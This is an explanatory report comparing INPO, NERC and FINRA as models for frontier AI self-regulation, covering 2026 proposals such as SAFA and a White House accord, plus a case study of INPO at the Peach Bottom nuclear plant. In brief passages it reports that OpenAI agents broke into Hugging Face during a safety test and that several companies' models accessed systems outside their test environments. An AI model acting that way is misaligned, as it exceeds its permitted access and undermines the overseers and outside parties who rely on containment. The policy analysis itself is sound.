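# Industry self-regulatory organizations (INPO, NERC and FINRA) as models for frontier AI

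## What an industry self-regulatory organization is

An industry self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that an industry runs or pays for, and that sets rules for its members and monitors or enforces compliance. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* (Hammond, 2016) notes that medieval merchant guilds and the rice exchanges of seventeenth-century Japan regulated their own members. The modern American form dates from the 1930s. Congress wanted control over Wall Street after the stock market crash of 1929, and the industry could accept a compromise in which brokers and exchanges regulated themselves under a federal agency's supervision.

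Three American bodies now come up most often as models for other industries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects and grades nuclear plants. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability rules for the electric grid, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers.

The current candidate for an SRO is frontier AI, meaning the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, set out the reasoning in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). If a company spends longer on safety testing, it releases its models later and loses customers to rivals. The companies hold the information a regulator would need, the technology changes faster than legislation, and some of the harms the companies themselves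 warn of would be irreversible. Thomas thinks finance faced similar problems and that SROs were a workable answer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would be modeled on FINRA, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), but would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

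### From a code of ethics to the force of law

A full self-regulatory organization decides who may join, writes rules, checks whether members follow them and punishes those who don't. It may also answer to a government agency that can overrule it. Many private bodies do only some of this, but the term "self-regulation" covers them too.

Voluntary codes are at the weak end of self-regulation. In the Australian Treasury's *Types of self-regulation in consumer markets in Australia*, a government taskforce found that codes ranged from simple codes of ethics to ones written as precisely as a statute, with their own schemes for settling customer disputes. A firm can sign a simple code without changing its behavior if nobody checks compliance and breaches have no consequences. The taskforce also observed, in the Australian Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation*,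 that industries regulate themselves when they have a reason to, such as winning over customers or heading off government rules.

A private club with inspections goes further, because its members agree to let inspectors in, accept a grade and fix the problems found. INPO is the standard example. Its power comes entirely from its members' agreement, so a company that ignored it would break a promise to its peers but would not, by that act alone, break the law.

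The strongest form is the supervised SRO, whose rules and penalties a government agency can approve, change or overturn. Hammond calls this an "audited" SRO and defines it as an industry body that can issue binding law under a federal agency's oversight. Congress sets up nearly all of these schemes by statute, and the statute usually requires firms to belong to the SRO to do business. The SRO drafts a rule and files it with the agency, which has at least some power to reject it. A member that the SRO has punished can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Some agencies can write or amend the SRO's rules themselves, while others can only respond to what the SRO sends them.

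Hammond separates supervised SROs from standards development organizations, which write technical standards but have no power to enforce them, though an agency may later adopt the standards as law. This distinction matters for the AI proposals because the organizations they describe are often called "standards bodies", a term that doesn't specify whether they could punish anyone.

### INPO, NERC and FINRA

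INPO was founded in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. One of its founders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear safety agency, that by April and May many in the industry saw the need for "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety". INPO says it was formally established that December, after a presidential commission had reported on the accident. Membership is voluntary. Every US utility with a nuclear plant has joined, but Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups were balking at joining in spring 2026. INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* puts its budget at about $110 million, mostly from dues that depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. About 375 people work there, some of them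 on loan from utilities. No agency oversees INPO. The NRC regulates the same plants separately, and INPO's authority comes from the utilities' chief executives, acting through its board.

NERC got its legal powers because of the 2003 blackout across the Northeast. Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which provided for a single organization to write and enforce reliability standards, "subject to Commission review" (U.S. Code, *Electric reliability*) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC's standards apply to the users, owners and operators of the transmission system and become legally enforceable once FERC approves them. NERC is funded by charges on load-serving entities, the companies that supply electricity to customers, and must submit its budget and those charges to FERC for approval (NERC, 2024). To approve a standard, FERC must find it just, reasonable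 and in the public interest, but the U.S. Code also requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

FINRA, which grew out of the New Deal compromise after the 1929 crash, is by far the largest of the three. In 2025 it had 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives. A firm must belong to FINRA to deal in securities with the public, though Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. Member firms also pay for FINRA. According to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), operating revenue was $1.66 billion, with 60 percent from regulatory fees and the rest from charges for particular services and from contract work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA's rules, budget and governance, and FINRA must file any fee change with the SEC.

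| | INPO | NERC | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Voluntary; every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs | Standards bind grid users, owners and operators by law | Compulsory for brokerage firms |
| **Source of rules** | INPO, working with its members | NERC drafts, FERC approves | FINRA drafts, SEC reviews |
| **Strongest penalty** | Pressure from other chief executives and on the utility's own board; mandatory recovery plan | Fines, which the 2005 act capped at $1 million a day per violation | Expulsion of a firm or a permanent bar on a person, which ends the right to trade |
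| **Public disclosure** | Plant reports and scores stay confidential | Standards and budgets go through FERC filings | Rule filings, accounts and penalty totals are public; board meetings are closed |
| **Supervising agency** | None (the NRC regulates the plants separately) | FERC | SEC |

INPO has the weakest formal powers in the table, but it has more influence over its members than the table can show, because it scores each plant from 1 to 5 and passes its evaluation reports to the insurer that the utilities jointly own. In the NRC's report, INPO also describes some of its recommendations as "mandatory", meaning that members have agreed to comply. If a member does not comply, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the utility's chief executive, then if necessary with the utility's board, or calls the utility before INPO's own board. In an older account in the NRC's files, INPO calls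 the arrangement unique because the industry oversees INPO while also giving it the authority to press individual members to change.

### The case for self-regulation

Supporters usually begin by arguing that people who work in an industry see its data first and understand it better than an agency's staff can, so they write rules that fit and know which breaches matter. They also argue that self-regulation is faster. Thomas points out that a minor change to a FINRA rule takes effect as soon as it is published, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it, while a major revision often takes a few months. Congress rarely moves that fast. BBB National Programs' *Why Industry Self-Regulation Thrives, Even in Highly Regulated Sectors* makes much the same argument about agility, though BBB National Programs runs self-regulatory schemes and has an interest in that conclusion.

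Funding is another reason to use an SRO. FINRA stresses that it works "at no cost to taxpayers", and Hammond, a critic of the present system, concedes that the big supervising agencies could not take over their SROs' work without extraordinary increases in staff and budget. An industry-funded body can also pay closer to market salaries, which matters where people who understand the technology are expensive to hire.

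Hammond cites the legal scholars William Birdthistle and Todd Henderson, who think self-regulation suits industries in which misconduct harms everyone but benefits only a few firms. The honest majority then has a reason to police the rest. Free riders can undermine this, because a firm outside the scheme can benefit from the public trust that other firms' safety efforts earn without bearing the cost. *Self-regulating industry behavior*, a study of trade association codes, identifies free riding as the economic obstacle to self-regulation and antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, as the legal one. Compulsory membership addresses free riding directly. It also makes expulsion a serious threat, because a firm loses very little from expulsion if it can keep trading.

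Some supporters want private ordering mainly because they distrust the alternative, a federal agency that licenses products or companies. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that Congress is slow and that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and companies have stronger procedural protections when an agency tries to penalize them. The paper proposes that industry bodies with real rulebooks and audits do more of the regulating, and that the federal government reinforce them, for example by tying its purchasing to their benchmarks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has sketched a version for AI in which independent technical organizations keep the testing standards up to date and accredited evaluators apply them.

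These people differ on how much government should remain. In *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy prefers an SRO to another federal commission but wants a federal supervisor able to reject or rewrite its binding rules. He would also have any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The slogan is "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) explains the appeal as a search for a middle option between laissez-faire and top-down control.

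### The case against

The oldest objection is capture, in which firms steer their regulator for their own benefit. This counts as a malfunction in an ordinary agency, but Hammond points out that industry control of an SRO is "an intentional design choice", so the worry is more about which firms have control. Large members can supply more committee members and staff time, and they can bear compliance costs that would put a small competitor out of business. Critics of financial SROs also fear that the body will become a cartel that moves money from investors to brokers. Thomas accepts that the risk is real but notes that the SEC has repeatedly compared SROs with other designs and concluded that their advantages outweigh it. However, the SEC is not a neutral judge, because SROs save it a lot of work.

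A related complaint is that penalties are weak because members are reluctant to punish one another. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people and suspended 235, but it expelled one firm out of roughly 3,200. It ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers, compared with the more than $96 million that Hammond reports for 2015. The drop could reflect softer enforcement or better-behaved brokers, and totals like these are not enough to determine which.

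Critics of FINRA's secrecy have a stronger case. FINRA exercises powers that most people would call governmental, and Washington (2025), in *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication*, describes SROs as both private nonprofits and government deputies. Yet the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal agencies' records, does not apply to FINRA. Representative Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican, objected in InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* that a body with government-level power should have government-level accountability. FINRA answers that it is already accountable because the SEC examines it, Congress can summon it, and it publishes its accounts and budget. Hammond doubts that this supervision is as strict as it sounds. Agencies tend to defer to their SROs, and courts then defer to the agencies, so a questionable decision can pass two reviews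 without anyone examining it closely.

Some critics want FINRA abolished. David Burton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in the Washington Examiner's *The fifth branch of government needs to go* that SROs are an unelected extra branch of government. In his view, FINRA's fees are taxes, its board meets in secret and picks its own successors, and Congress should return its powers to the SEC. A bill now before Congress would do roughly that, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*. Brad Sherman, the senior Democrat at a House subcommittee hearing in March 2026, also raised the question and called it the policy issue before Congress, as Longo (2026) reported in *Dem Lawmaker Questions If Finra Should Be Folded into SEC*.

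Burton complains that FINRA "is not controlled by industry" and answers to nobody else either, which is nearly the reverse of the capture argument that industry has too much say. People who worry about capture mostly want a stronger supervising agency, and Hammond finds broad agreement among scholars on that point. Abolishing FINRA would also be a large undertaking. By Burton's figures, FINRA has about 4,200 employees and the SEC about 4,100, so the SEC would have to roughly double in size to do all of FINRA's work with as many people as FINRA has now.

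## The bodies proposed for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, after a group of AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments and Develops Broader Executive Order* lists the Forum's aims as advancing safety research, working out best practices for building and releasing frontier models, and sharing information with lawmakers, academics and others. By April 2026, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, according to Thomas.

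The Forum can recommend a practice but can't make anyone adopt it. No statute gives it authority, no agency supervises it, and companies don't have to join. A member that disliked a recommendation could ignore it or leave the Forum, and still sell its models. INPO is also voluntary, but the Forum's founding aims include nothing as demanding as INPO's inspections.

### Thomas's supervised SRO

In April 2026 Thomas proposed turning the Forum into a supervised SRO. Congress would create a supervising agency and make Forum membership compulsory for companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending. The agency would then recognize the Forum as the industry's SRO. The rules would cover only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems acting dangerously on their own. They could set a minimum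 testing period before release, require outside audits or make companies spend a minimum share of revenue on safety.

In Thomas's example, a new model scores above a set level on the Forum's test of biological risk, so the developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before releasing it. If the results were bad, the developer would have to add safeguards or not release the model. If the developer skipped the process, the Forum could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the Forum failed to act, a supervising agency with its own enforcement powers could sue to suspend the model. In extreme cases, a developer could lose the right to operate.

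Three months later, Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, filled in the proposal's institutional details and changed several of them. The April version called for a new supervising agency, while the July version would build one out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. CAISI's testing work would move into the supervisor, and its standards work would stay with its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Thomas argues that formal independence now matters little because the president can fire the heads of independent agencies at will, so the supervisor should be chosen for its expertise. The SEC has the most experience overseeing SROs but lacks the expertise to evaluate a model for biological or cyber threats. CAISI has that expertise, but it sits in a department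 that traditionally promotes industry. Thomas accepts this drawback because any supervisor will now follow the party in power.

Independence would therefore have to come from the SRO's board. Thomas's April proposal gave every member company a seat. Under the July version, the companies would together elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. (FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.) A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry governors block anyone they expected to be tough on them. The supervisor's veto wouldn't help, because it couldn't put a blocked candidate on the board.

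Thomas expects an SRO left to itself to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. To prevent this, the supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. FERC can already order NERC to propose a standard, and the SEC can already rewrite FINRA's rules, so the July design combines two existing powers. It is slower than the April design because constitutional limits on private bodies require the supervisor to approve every new rule before it takes effect. Under the April design, minor changes such as an updated test could have taken effect at once, as they do at FINRA. Speed is one of the main arguments for an SRO, and slow approval by the supervisor would weaken it.

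Thomas finds enforcement the least developed part of the other AI proposals. They broadly agree that models should meet standards before release, but they don't describe who would check or what would happen if a developer objected. In Thomas's version, examiners would audit a model at every stage, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models that a company used only internally would also have to pass the tests. A developer that disputed a finding would first go through a settlement process meant to fix the problem. Formal cases would be rare, and decisions could be appealed to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The SRO would order lighter sanctions such as extra testing or closer monitoring, and the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines.

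Thomas thinks competitors would enforce rules against one another, because any given rule burdens some companies more than others, and somebody will always gain from seeing it enforced. That is plausible, but a company that expects to be examined next also has a reason to go easy on its rivals. Under Thomas's proposal, the SRO would also have a legal duty to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for neglecting that duty or act against a developer directly.

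A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the SRO, within limits set by Congress. The April version had relied on fees from developers. Computing providers would pass the levy on to all their customers, making it harder for any single developer to use its contribution as leverage. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as the benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer, and doesn't expect Congress to let civil servants earn that much. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who might need a license from the SRO to sign off on tests. The officers would form a committee, modeled on one at NERC, that could warn the board directly about new risks.

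Most of this needs an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The developers would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency high salaries, industry funding and fast procedures. Part of the case for an SRO is that Congress has repeatedly given SROs this combination and, by Thomas's account, has never given it to a direct regulator.

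### Google, Hassabis and Bessent

In June 2026 Google published a framework for federal AI governance that also borrowed FINRA's structure. Google called the proposed body a "FARO". According to Thomas, the rules would cover foreign models too. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed in July with a plan in a personal essay, summarized in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A board of independent technical experts would review AI models, the industry would pay for the staff and computing power, and the federal government would oversee the body. The body would work with government agencies and the national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Hassabis wanted it running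 before the end of the year. The plan won praise from Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and from both Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who are usually bitter rivals.

Thomas and Hassabis disagree about who should sit on the board. Hassabis imagines winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Thomas wants people with judgment and political skill, more like activist investors than eminent academics. They disagree partly because Hassabis's experts would review models, while Thomas's governors would approve rules and settle disputes. A researcher who is very good at judging models could still be poor at standing up to the companies that build them.

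The administration also had a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop it. When Claims Journal published its account on July 20, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and President Donald Trump had not yet done so. The month before, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies called these interventions excessive, so a standing body with known rules had some appeal for them. The plan would also have given Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks a larger role in setting safety standards. But its design is hard to judge because it was unclear which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

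### Proposals that start from government

OpenAI's blueprint gives the central role to a government institution. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* came out on June 2, 2026, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it would write recent and pending state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, into federal law and then override the states' own rules. It would also strengthen CAISI. Thomas agrees with OpenAI that CAISI has the right expertise to build on, but would have CAISI supervise an industry body.

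Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has favored an agency modeled on aviation regulation, while Altman has favored an international model based on nuclear governance. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design before it can carry passengers, so under a similar scheme a developer would have to satisfy public officials instead of a body it helped to run. An international body would address a different weakness, since an American SRO can't inspect a developer in another country without that country's consent. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that frontier AI needed both national and international standards.

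### How the industry plan lost its supervisor

The FINRA-style proposals of the summer all assumed that a federal agency would back the industry's body. The White House considered such a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order for it. Then Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed the idea and the process stalled, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, wrote that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. The draft order never won enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

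The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Congress was moving slowly, with the November midterm elections approaching. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies had begun their own talks before Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body, The Straits Times reported. Pressure had also grown after a recent accident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of open-source AI code, during a safety test.

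### What SAFA would do

On September 24, The Information reported that the three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, the plan so far is for SAFA to support outside testing of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, create qualifications for independent auditors and auditing firms, and write the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation.

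A body could do all of this without inspecting or punishing a company. It would then be what Hammond calls a standards development organization, even if its founders had modeled it on FINRA.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up as the tests become more complicated. They would like to add to CAISI's tests, but how the two bodies would divide the work is unclear. Membership is also undecided. The companies don't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some people in the industry fear that those competitors would have little say in standards that might later apply to them.

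Nobody has publicly said what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules, and this is where the comparison with FINRA is weakest. Without a law like the one that makes FINRA membership compulsory, a developer that SAFA expelled could keep releasing models. SAFA's power would have to come from its members' consent, as INPO's does. The companies could sign contracts agreeing to fines or delayed releases, but they haven't announced any.

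| | Thomas's July design | Hassabis's standards body | The Bessent plan | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Functions** | Writes rules, tests models, audits developers | Reviews models and develops tests | Vets models; tests unclear | Sets standards for testing, incident reports and auditors; own testing undecided |
| **Supervising agency** | New agency built from CAISI | Federal government | SEC | None |
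| **Funding** | Levy on computing providers | Industry | Unclear | Not announced |
| **Board** | Majority of independent governors | Independent technical experts | Not announced | Not announced; candidates for chair under discussion |
| **Penalties** | Extra testing and monitoring from the SRO; suspensions and large fines from the supervisor | Not specified | Not announced | Not specified |

The working group has also discussed who might run SAFA. Its candidates for the top posts include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg are also on the list. The possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board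 and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached some of these people. The list draws on both political parties, which could help SAFA survive a change of government. Christiano's position at OpenAI suggests that conflicts of interest may be hard to avoid in such a small field. FINRA does not count a governor as independent if that person has a material business relationship with a member. A similar rule at SAFA might exclude many of the people who know frontier models best.

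One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution. Stan reported that Bill Gates objected more broadly in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. SAFA could answer the first objection by publishing standards that its members visibly follow, but Gates's objection would remain as long as no government could overrule SAFA.

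The detailed reporting on SAFA dates from late September. The companies had not publicly launched it as of early December 2026, so a start by the end of the year is still a target.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, five days after the SAFA report, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, as did Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the government-backed regulator, and xAI, which had stayed out of the Forum.

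Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
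3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Companies should also prevent their models from hacking into technical systems or otherwise accessing them in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which models accessed systems outside their test environments.

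The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei considered the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks was happier with it and credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

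On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The outside layers are needed because an internal team can find a problem and still be overruled by executives. An auditor and a board committee give the warning two more chances to be heeded. But if the board also decides to go ahead, the accord gives no outside body the power to stop the company.

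The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. This helps SAFA because three of the six companies were already planning to do so, but the president's encouragement doesn't exempt them from antitrust law. SAFA's work on auditor qualifications could also make the accord's third layer more specific, since companies would otherwise have to decide for themselves who counts as a competent auditor. If Meta, xAI and Nvidia stayed outside SAFA, they could still choose auditors who didn't meet its standards.

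Trump was also planning a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported that month. A presidential task force could recommend a federal supervisor for SAFA, but only Congress could make membership compulsory and SAFA's rules legally binding, as FINRA's are.

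## How nuclear operators inspect and grade one another

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. In 1977, a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and the operators had made a similar mistake. They corrected it before it did serious harm, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island heard about the incident.

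After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter asked John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to lead an investigation. The Kemeny Commission reported that October and blamed people and organizations more than equipment. It wanted the industry to set standards for management and operating practice and to arrange independent evaluations of how well plants met them. Utilities had spent the summer planning INPO, and the commission suggested that the new institute might do this work. INPO opened that December. Besides evaluating plants, it circulates reports on mishaps so that operators can learn from what happened at other plants.

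### One evaluation, step by step

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so outsiders rarely see how one works. Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, is an exception. The president of the Philadelphia Electric Company sent the NRC a file of INPO's letters, grades and field notes on the plant, going back to 1984 (Austin, 1988).

A standard INPO evaluation takes about two weeks on site and happens roughly every two years. INPO returned to Peach Bottom in December 1985, after only one year, because its previous team had found performance getting worse. The new team included INPO staff and peer evaluators, who are employees on loan from other plants. Two of these peers helped examine how the plant's operators worked.

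The evaluators filled in a form for each area of work. Each form began with a performance objective, for example that managers should monitor what happens at the plant and use what they see to improve it. The evaluator then wrote a finding, which described how the plant fell short, and a recommendation. One finding at Peach Bottom was that managers and supervisors spent too little time watching and coaching their staff. INPO recommended that they observe operations and maintenance often, enforce the plant's policies and check that repairs and corrections were made. The form also noted a related finding from the year before, which showed that the plant had not fixed the problem.

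On January 3, 1986, four days before the exit meeting, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent extracts from the notes to James Everett, Philadelphia Electric's chief executive. Pate had marked the recurring problems in the margin and wrote that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". At the exit meeting, INPO presented the findings to Everett and the company's president. Pate had asked to see the two of them alone afterward to discuss the overall grade. INPO gave Peach Bottom a 5, which it called "marginal", on a scale where 1 is the best grade.

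INPO leaves some of its most useful criticism out of the formal report. After the previous evaluation, it had given Everett a separate page of "subjective comments." INPO wrote that supervisors were unwilling to confront people who did poor work, and that plant managers hesitated to enforce high standards because they thought someone higher in the company would overrule them. These were among the main problems at Peach Bottom, but an evaluator can't prove them the way one can prove that a valve is leaking, and a company would hate to read about them in a newspaper.

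In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees described an annual closed meeting where INPO's president showed utility chief executives their plants' latest grades, with each utility named. An executive whose plant had a 5 had to sit among those whose plants had done well. No fine followed, but utility executives cared most about the opinion of these peers.

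### The ladder of pressure at Peach Bottom

INPO could not impose formal penalties, so it had to rely on persuasion at Peach Bottom. It visited more often, brought in people from other utilities and finally bypassed the chief executive and went to the board. The NRC was also applying pressure during this time.

| | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| **December 1984–January 1985** | Finds declining performance and warns the chief executive | |
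| **December 1985–January 1986** | Gives the plant a 5 | |
| **April–June 1986** | Sends a team to check progress; Pate meets the chief executive privately | Criticizes management in a formal assessment; imposes a $200,000 penalty |
| **October–November 1986** | Raises the grade to 4 | Its chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| **March 1987** | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| **August–September 1987** | Briefs a committee of the company's board; gives the plant a 5 again | Rejects the company's claim that the problems were mostly confined to the plant |
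| **January 1988** | Writes to the board committee and asks for copies to go to the NRC, the insurer and the plant's co-owners | |
| **Summer 1988** | | Decides to fine the company and some of its employees |

The first steps achieved little. Philadelphia Electric's managers were so defensive about the grade of 5 that Pate wrote Everett a special letter. In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to discuss a mistake operators had made with the control rods in March. Other plants had made similar mistakes, but Peach Bottom's operators had not been trained to learn from them. When the NRC issued the June penalty, it also described "a generally complacent attitude by the operations staff." The company wrote an improvement plan, then a more comprehensive one, and reorganized its nuclear management at the end of 1986.

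On March 31, 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Interviewees later told the company's investigators that almost every control room operator had slept or stopped paying attention at some point in the preceding months. They also described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

After the shutdown, INPO set up a five-member industry panel, at Everett's request, to advise on the recovery. The panel twice told the company's leaders that they were refusing to accept the head office's share of the responsibility. In October, two executives from other utilities joined an INPO team that examined the head office. When the team presented its results, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

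Pate had already gone to the board in August, when he told its nuclear committee that the company's recovery plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but that the improvements probably wouldn't last. In December he asked to see the records of the company's internal investigation. The company resisted, and Pate had to insist that a safety organization had an inherent right to the facts. INPO's reviewer found about seven inches of interview documents but no written analysis of them.

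INPO's escalation reached its highest level with Pate's letter of January 11, 1988, in which he told the committee that management had ignored years of warnings. He wrote that the company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, yet nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable. INPO later asked the company to make the letter public. In a cover note to the NRC, the company's president maintained that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", but accepted full responsibility for the inadequate response on behalf of senior management. Both the president and Everett left that year. By August the company had a new chairman and chief executive, Joseph Paquette.

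More than two years before the shutdown, INPO had correctly identified weak accountability and a head office that didn't support high standards. But its private pressure fixed neither problem. Its grades were not a reliable warning either, as it raised the plant's grade from 5 to 4 less than five months before the NRC closed it. Operators behave better when they know an evaluation team is in the building, so a visit of a few weeks could easily miss what happened on an ordinary night shift.

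Six General Electric engineers did see it. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 and put them on the shifts to help make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told Philadelphia Electric's management what they saw, and when that didn't work, they told the NRC. The NRC could act on the information the same day, which INPO could not have done.

INPO's influence is easier to see in what happened to the executives. The NRC's commissioners had also rejected the idea that the trouble was confined to the plant, so the letter's argument wasn't new to the board. But the letter came from the industry's own body, identified the failures at the top and went to every director. It also arrived when both reactors had been idle for nine months and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. A board with two working reactors might have ignored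 it. Rees thought that INPO's peer pressure depended on having the NRC behind it, and Peach Bottom is good evidence for this.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Plant employees are more willing to speak openly to INPO because its reports stay private. When a supervisor admits to cutting corners, a colleague from another plant can use the admission to write a recommendation. If the remark could end up in a lawsuit or on the evening news, the company's lawyers would tell the supervisor to keep quiet.

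The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, tested this privacy in court. In June 1982 it asked the NRC for nineteen categories of documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC replied that its files included INPO reports on significant events at plants, which INPO had shared with it under an agreement. In 1984 the NRC refused to release the reports, and the group sued. Judge Harry Edwards recounted the refusal and the lawsuit in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, when the case reached the federal appeals court in Washington.

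The reports drew on candid comments from plant employees, according to the summary in ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The full appeals court ruled for the NRC in August 1992, holding that the government may withhold any commercial or financial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally make public. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 Under Critical Mass* (1993).

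The group had asked for INPO's event reports, which are separate from its graded evaluations, although people often cite the ruling as protection for the grades. The court's rule would probably also cover an evaluation that a utility voluntarily gave the NRC. For AI, the event reports may be the more useful precedent. A developer could tell a government agency about a near miss and have some confidence that a rival or a journalist couldn't get the details from the agency. However, the court's rule applies to voluntary information and does not automatically cover a report that the law requires.

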